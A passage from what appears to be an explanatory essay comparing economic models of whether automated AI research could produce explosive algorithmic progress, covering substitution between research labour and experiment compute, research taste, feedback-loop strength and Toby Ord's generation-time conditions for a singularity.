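| 0.83 | nearly all | 56% |

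(These are approximate calculations from his input distributions, not results that he reports.)

Lowering σ from 0.61 to zero cuts the share of draws that explode from 56% to 34%, which most people would call a substantial change in a forecast. σ still explains little of the variance because each draw either explodes or doesn't, and the outcome is close to a coin toss even when σ is known. Raising σ above 0.61 doesn't change the share. Even at one or higher, where the capability condition would hold automatically, the share would stay at 56% because the efficiency condition would still fail in the remaining draws.

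### Experiments outside the race

Tadepalli's σ describes how well one research task substitutes for another, and therefore how well AI labour substitutes for human labour. His model leaves out experiment compute, so its insensitivity to σ is not evidence about the elasticity between thinking and experiments.

If Tadepalli's research effort R replaces cognitive labour in the CES function for thinking and experiments, research speed again has a ceiling when the number of chips is fixed. With equal shares and an elasticity of 0.83 between the two, research could go at most 32 times as fast as today, even if AI met both of his conditions and took over every task that people now do, because automation raises the ceiling set by human tasks but does not change the one set by experiments.

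With an elasticity of one between thinking and experiments, there is no ceiling, but his baseline can tolerate almost no bottleneck. Since efficiency returns are 1.07, thinking would have to account for more than 93% of marginal research output. Ho and Whitfill guessed that thinking's share in AI laboratories was about a third.

Experiments enter Tadepalli's calculation only in the range for the growth of research inputs. If compute for experiments counts as an input alongside staff, Ho and Whitfill's figures imply that inputs grew by about 1.15 log points a year instead of 0.86. He uses 1.15 only as the upper end of the range. Using it as the central value lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80, and the baseline no longer explodes at any σ.

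## Models that add to or replace a fixed elasticity, 2025 and 2026

Tadepalli's two conditions leave in place the ceiling set by fixed experiments. That ceiling depends on σ keeping the same value below one while thinking becomes millions of times more plentiful, and on nothing outside the CES function making each experiment more valuable. Several models from 2025 and 2026 drop one of these assumptions.

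### Research that grows with the logarithm of labour

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a research function that rises with the logarithm of labour. Each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same amount of research, so extra researchers help less and less, but there is no fixed ceiling. For illustration, set today's labour and research effort to one, keep experiments fixed, and let

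F = 1 + b ln L,

where b is labour's share of marginal research output today.

With b at one half, the logarithmic function gives 2.2 times the research effort for ten times the labour, 4.5 times for a thousand times the labour and 7.9 times for a million. With σ = 0.71 and equal shares, a thousand times the labour gives 4.9 times the effort and a million gives 5.6, with a ceiling of about 6. So for any increase in labour that a laboratory could achieve, the logarithmic function gives hardly more research effort than σ = 0.71 does. It would take about 10^27 times today's labour for the function to reach the 32-fold ceiling that goes with σ = 0.83.

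Labour's share, s, equals b/F here, so it falls towards zero as research grows. If the returns to research (r) are 3, acceleration ends once labour has grown 2.7-fold, compared with about sixfold at σ = 0.71.

This function still has an elasticity of substitution, but not a constant one. If doubling both inputs doubles research, then

σ = 1 − s.

The elasticity starts at 0.5 when labour's share is one half, rises to 0.89 after a thousandfold increase in labour, and approaches one but never reaches it. So an elasticity below one at every input ratio doesn't have to produce a ceiling on output. The CES function produces a ceiling because it keeps σ constant.

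Even these steeply diminishing returns allow a lot of progress if labour grows fast enough. If labour grows tenfold a year for ten years, research effort rises each year by 1.15 times today's level. Before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, the decade then produces as much research as 68 years at today's effort. This is about two thirds of what MacAskill and Moorhouse consider likely, which is a century of progress in a decade. They expect the speed-up to vary between fields, with mathematics and computer science gaining more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. In the formula, b would be lower for those fields.

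### Research taste outside the CES function

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, keeps σ constant in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) but adds an input that the ceiling doesn't limit. The model predicts when AI will fully automate coding and how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, distinguishes coding from research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.

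The model combines the inputs in three steps.

1. People and AI systems share the coding tasks, which combine through a CES function with a task elasticity of 0.33 (ρ = −2). The result is coding labour, L.
2. Coding labour and experiment compute, K, together produce experiments. Both have diminishing returns of their own, and the median ρ is −0.155, which puts σ at about 0.87:

   X = [γ(K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − γ)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

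3. Research effort is X multiplied by research taste, T.

The modellers based the second step on interviews and surveys about how much faster research would go with different inputs. They estimated that ten times the experiment compute would multiply research effort by about 2.5, a hundred times the coding labour would multiply it by about 2, and unlimited coding labour would multiply it by at most 15. With ρ = −0.155, the 15-fold ceiling implies a γ of about 0.66. The formula then gives 2.6 for the increase in compute and 2.0 for the hundredfold increase in coding labour, so the three estimates are consistent.

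The value of σ depends mostly on the ceiling. At σ = 1 and γ = 0.61, ten times the compute would still give 2.5 times the effort, and a hundred times the coding labour would give 2.4 times instead of 2, a difference few researchers could detect. The modellers' 90% range for the ceiling is 2 to 201, which corresponds to a σ between about 0.62 and 0.93 if γ is unchanged.

Whether growth explodes nevertheless doesn't depend on σ. Suppose coding is so abundant that X has reached its ceiling, and that taste doubles m times whenever algorithmic quality (A) doubles. With chips fixed, the idea production function becomes

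dA/dt = constant × A^(φ+m).

Growth is explosive if φ + m exceeds one, which is Whitfill and Wu's condition for σ above one, with m in place of λ. The AI Futures modellers call this explosive growth a taste-only singularity, and it occurs in 38% of their simulations. In the median simulation, each doubling of taste takes 20% longer than the last, which implies m is about 0.8 times the value needed for explosive growth.

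σ still affects the speed of takeoff, because it limits how much automated coding can help. The post says that improvements in coding "matter less and less" once the supply of experiment compute becomes the bottleneck. Adding experiment compute to the group's earlier model moved its forecast for superhuman coding back by about a year, out of a total delay of about five.

It is hard to know how far taste can improve. The modellers assume that the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median one, and that each doubling of effective compute improves AI taste by the same number of human standard deviations. An AI system nine standard deviations above the median would get about 45 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. No human data extend that far, although the model slows the gains as taste nears an assumed limit. A shortage of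 experiments could also limit taste, because researchers acquire it by seeing what works and it may become outdated as the frontier moves.

Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, thinks takeoff will be faster than in the simulations. He raises the chance that superintelligence arrives less than three years after automated coding from 43% to 60%. One of his reasons, similar to Davidson's several-routes argument, is that laboratories with abundant labour would move to research that needs less compute.

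Compute still matters in the model. In *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post that uses a modified version of the model, a tenfold cut in all of a company's research and training compute makes takeoff about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The exponent of 0.65 on experiment compute accounts for a 4.5-fold slowdown once coding is abundant. The rest comes from smaller training runs, which need better algorithms to reach the same capability, and those algorithms get harder to find.

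METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures model to 8. It combines labour and compute with σ = 1 and leaves out full automation and superhuman taste. If compute keeps growing, its median forecast is that AI does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032, and in most simulations research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. The model produces these gains without full automation or a taste-only singularity, which suggests that compute growth matters at least as much as the details of the feedback loop, but the result doesn't show what would happen if the supply of chips were fixed.

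### Feedback from ideas to both inputs

A model of automated research at constant compute, discussed on LessWrong, is based on the further objection that a CES function describes how inputs combine within a period, whereas an explosion depends on how today's discoveries change the productivity of those inputs later.

In the notation used here, the model is

dA/dt = θA^φ (A^e K)^(γλ) (A^ν L)^((1−γ)λ),

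with K and L now fixed. The exponent e again measures how much better algorithms increase the number of useful experiments, and ν (nu) does the same for the output of AI researchers. If better algorithms only let the laboratory run more copies of the same AI, ν is one. It is higher if they also make each copy a better researcher. The total exponent on A is

p = φ + λ[γe + (1 − γ)ν],

and growth explodes if p exceeds one.

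For example, suppose φ = 0, λ = 0.8, γ = 0.5 and e = 1, and the first doubling of algorithm quality takes six months. If ν = 1, then p = 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about ten years. If ν = 2, then p = 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. Ten doublings then take under three years, and the equation gives infinite quality in just under four.

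The model's conclusion therefore depends most on how much algorithmic progress improves the researchers, which nobody has yet measured. The model's proponent suspects that Erdil and Besiroglu disagree with the AI Futures Project mainly about the size of this effect.

The objection is right that σ alone can't settle the question, but the model's conclusion depends on σ too. Its equation multiplies powers of the two inputs, which assumes that σ equals one. The proponent agrees that a CES function could replace it. If σ is below one, the input that improves more slowly eventually limits research, and p becomes φ plus λ times the smaller of e and ν. In the example with ν = 2, that lowers p from 1.2 to 0.8, and the explosion fizzles out.

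How long acceleration lasts before then also depends on σ. With equal initial shares, it continues until algorithms have improved 243-fold if σ is 0.83, and 16-fold if σ is 0.71. The elasticity has no effect only if e and ν are equal, as in Davidson's argument about experiments needing less compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes to the opposite extreme and leaves out labour. Algorithms improve according to

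dA/dt = constant × A^φ K^λ, with φ < 1,

so experiment compute is the only input besides past progress. The reasoning is that compute, and not research labour, may be the main bottleneck. There is no σ to choose because there is nothing to substitute for experiments, and no explosion is possible on a fixed stock of chips. This simplification suits a forecast of what slower compute growth would do. It can't help decide whether AI researchers could replace experiments, since it assumes that they can't.

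### Measuring the loop without choosing a function

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a research function at all. They argue that its form depends on the returns to intelligence and on how AI systems differ from people, and that we understand neither well. Instead, they multiply the responses around the loop. Progress in algorithms accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1.

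Each response is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. The product of these responses is therefore the percentage improvement that a one percent improvement produces after one trip around the loop. If the product is above one, improvements grow with each trip.

They calibrate the condition by measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for comparing models across benchmarks. They find that a one-point rise in the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since the launch of coding agents is 9%.

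The loop therefore has about 60% of the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. If the 9% stayed constant, each improvement would lead to a further improvement 60% as large, then another 60% as large as that, and so on. Progress would eventually settle at 2.5 times the rate that growth in outside inputs alone would support.

The estimate could be too high or too low. It relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up, and the AI Futures Project's post cites a METR study in which people systematically overestimated this. But Tom Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the figure has been rising. In a METR note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

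Experiments affect that same link. If capability and experiment compute are strong complements and compute stays fixed, each further point on the index raises research productivity by less. A single measurement of 9% doesn't show this, because σ determines how the figure changes, not its current value. The recent rise suggests that AI's growing usefulness has outweighed any growing shortage of experiments. But laboratories were buying many more chips at the time, so the rise is weak evidence of what would happen if they stopped.

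Complementarity can also return somewhere else in the loop. Suppose a model needs two processes whose computing costs add up, and AI can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency is then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂,

which is a CES function with an elasticity of 0.5, this time between two kinds of algorithm. If the two processes cost the same at first, unlimited improvement in one can only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, since AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, such as making inference cheaper, and least with new network architectures.

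They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms but not at most other work. The loop depends only on skill at optimising algorithms, so an explosion in algorithmic efficiency could affect the economy much less than its speed suggests.

If better AI brings in more revenue, the laboratory can buy more compute for experiments, inference and training, so the supply of experiments is no longer fixed. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that includes these economic loops as well as the core loop. Together, the loops could sustain acceleration even if the core loop is too weak to do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of the calibration, partly because they expect these loops to be slower than the core loop.

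Much of the missing evidence is in laboratories' own records. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how laboratories divide research spending among people, data, experiments and inference, and how many technical advances come from AI. They ask specifically for the training compute of models since 2024, staff numbers by seniority and role, and spending on experiments by research area over time. They also ask for a price index for research inputs, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't.

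Several years of spending shares, with the inference that runs AI researchers counted as labour, would be especially useful for the dispute about σ.

### The time around the loop

A laboratory has to design, train and deploy a new system before that system can help build the next one. Every equation so far leaves out this delay and treats improvement as continuous, with each discovery immediately making the researchers better. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and argues that a singularity is possible only if it shrinks towards zero.

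He first shows that growth can keep accelerating forever without a singularity, even in continuous time. Let dA/dt = f(A). The time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A), so there is a singularity only if that integral is finite. If f(A) = A ln A, the integral is infinite, and A grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but finite on every date. The logarithmic research function behaves this way if φ and λ equal one and labour grows in proportion to A. Such cases can't occur in the usual equation, dA/dt = cA^p, because any p above one produces a singularity.

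With a fixed generation time they become the normal case. However large the improvement in each generation, only finitely many generations fit into a finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Let T_n be the duration of the nth trip around the loop. Ord proves that a singularity requires two things:

- the total T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time;
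- capability grows without limit over those generations.

Neither can make up for the other. If T_n shrinks as 1/n, the total time is infinite and there is no singularity, even if capability multiplies by 2^A in every generation. If T_n shrinks as 1/n^1.01, the total time is finite, and adding only 1/n to capability in each generation is enough for a singularity. Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and all the later doublings fit into the next six months.

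The table applies Ord's reasoning to the earlier example, where p = 1.5 and algorithms initially triple every year, to show how much difference a fixed generation time makes. In continuous time, A reaches infinity after 1.8 years. With discrete generations, A grows by the following factors.

| Generation time | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 27 | 10,000 | over 10^15 |
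| 6 months | 11 | 124 | 15,000 |
| 12 months | 5 | 19 | 113 |

The singularity disappears in every row, but this makes little difference for a laboratory with three-month generations, whose algorithms would reach physical limits only a year or two later than in the continuous model. Progress is much slower under the same equation if each generation takes a year. The length of a generation therefore seems to matter more over the next few years than whether the model has a singularity.

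σ doesn't appear in Ord's conditions. He models AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency and doesn't treat experiments as a separate input. They can still matter through the generation time. A laboratory that must wait three months for a training run can't complete a generation in less, however many AI researchers it has and however well they substitute for compute in other ways. Better algorithms can shorten the run, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that this could continue towards zero. Some loops are much faster, such as an AI system rewriting its own scaffolding in seconds, but he expects their gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't improve.

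Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would have four phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. It accelerates as AI shortens the generations, then becomes exponential again, but much faster, once the generations can't get any shorter. Finally, it slows as AI approaches a limit on what is achievable. Ord considers a tenfold increase in speed dangerous even without a singularity, because it would fit a decade of progress into each year.

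Ord also warns against reading too much into local measurements like that of Cunningham and colleagues. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future path, so a loop strength above or below one today is only limited evidence about the outcome. He suggests also tracking how the loop strength changes, which depends on σ in a CES model, and how far generation times can fall. Frontier laboratories already know their generation times, and Ord proposes requiring them to report these for both pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows.
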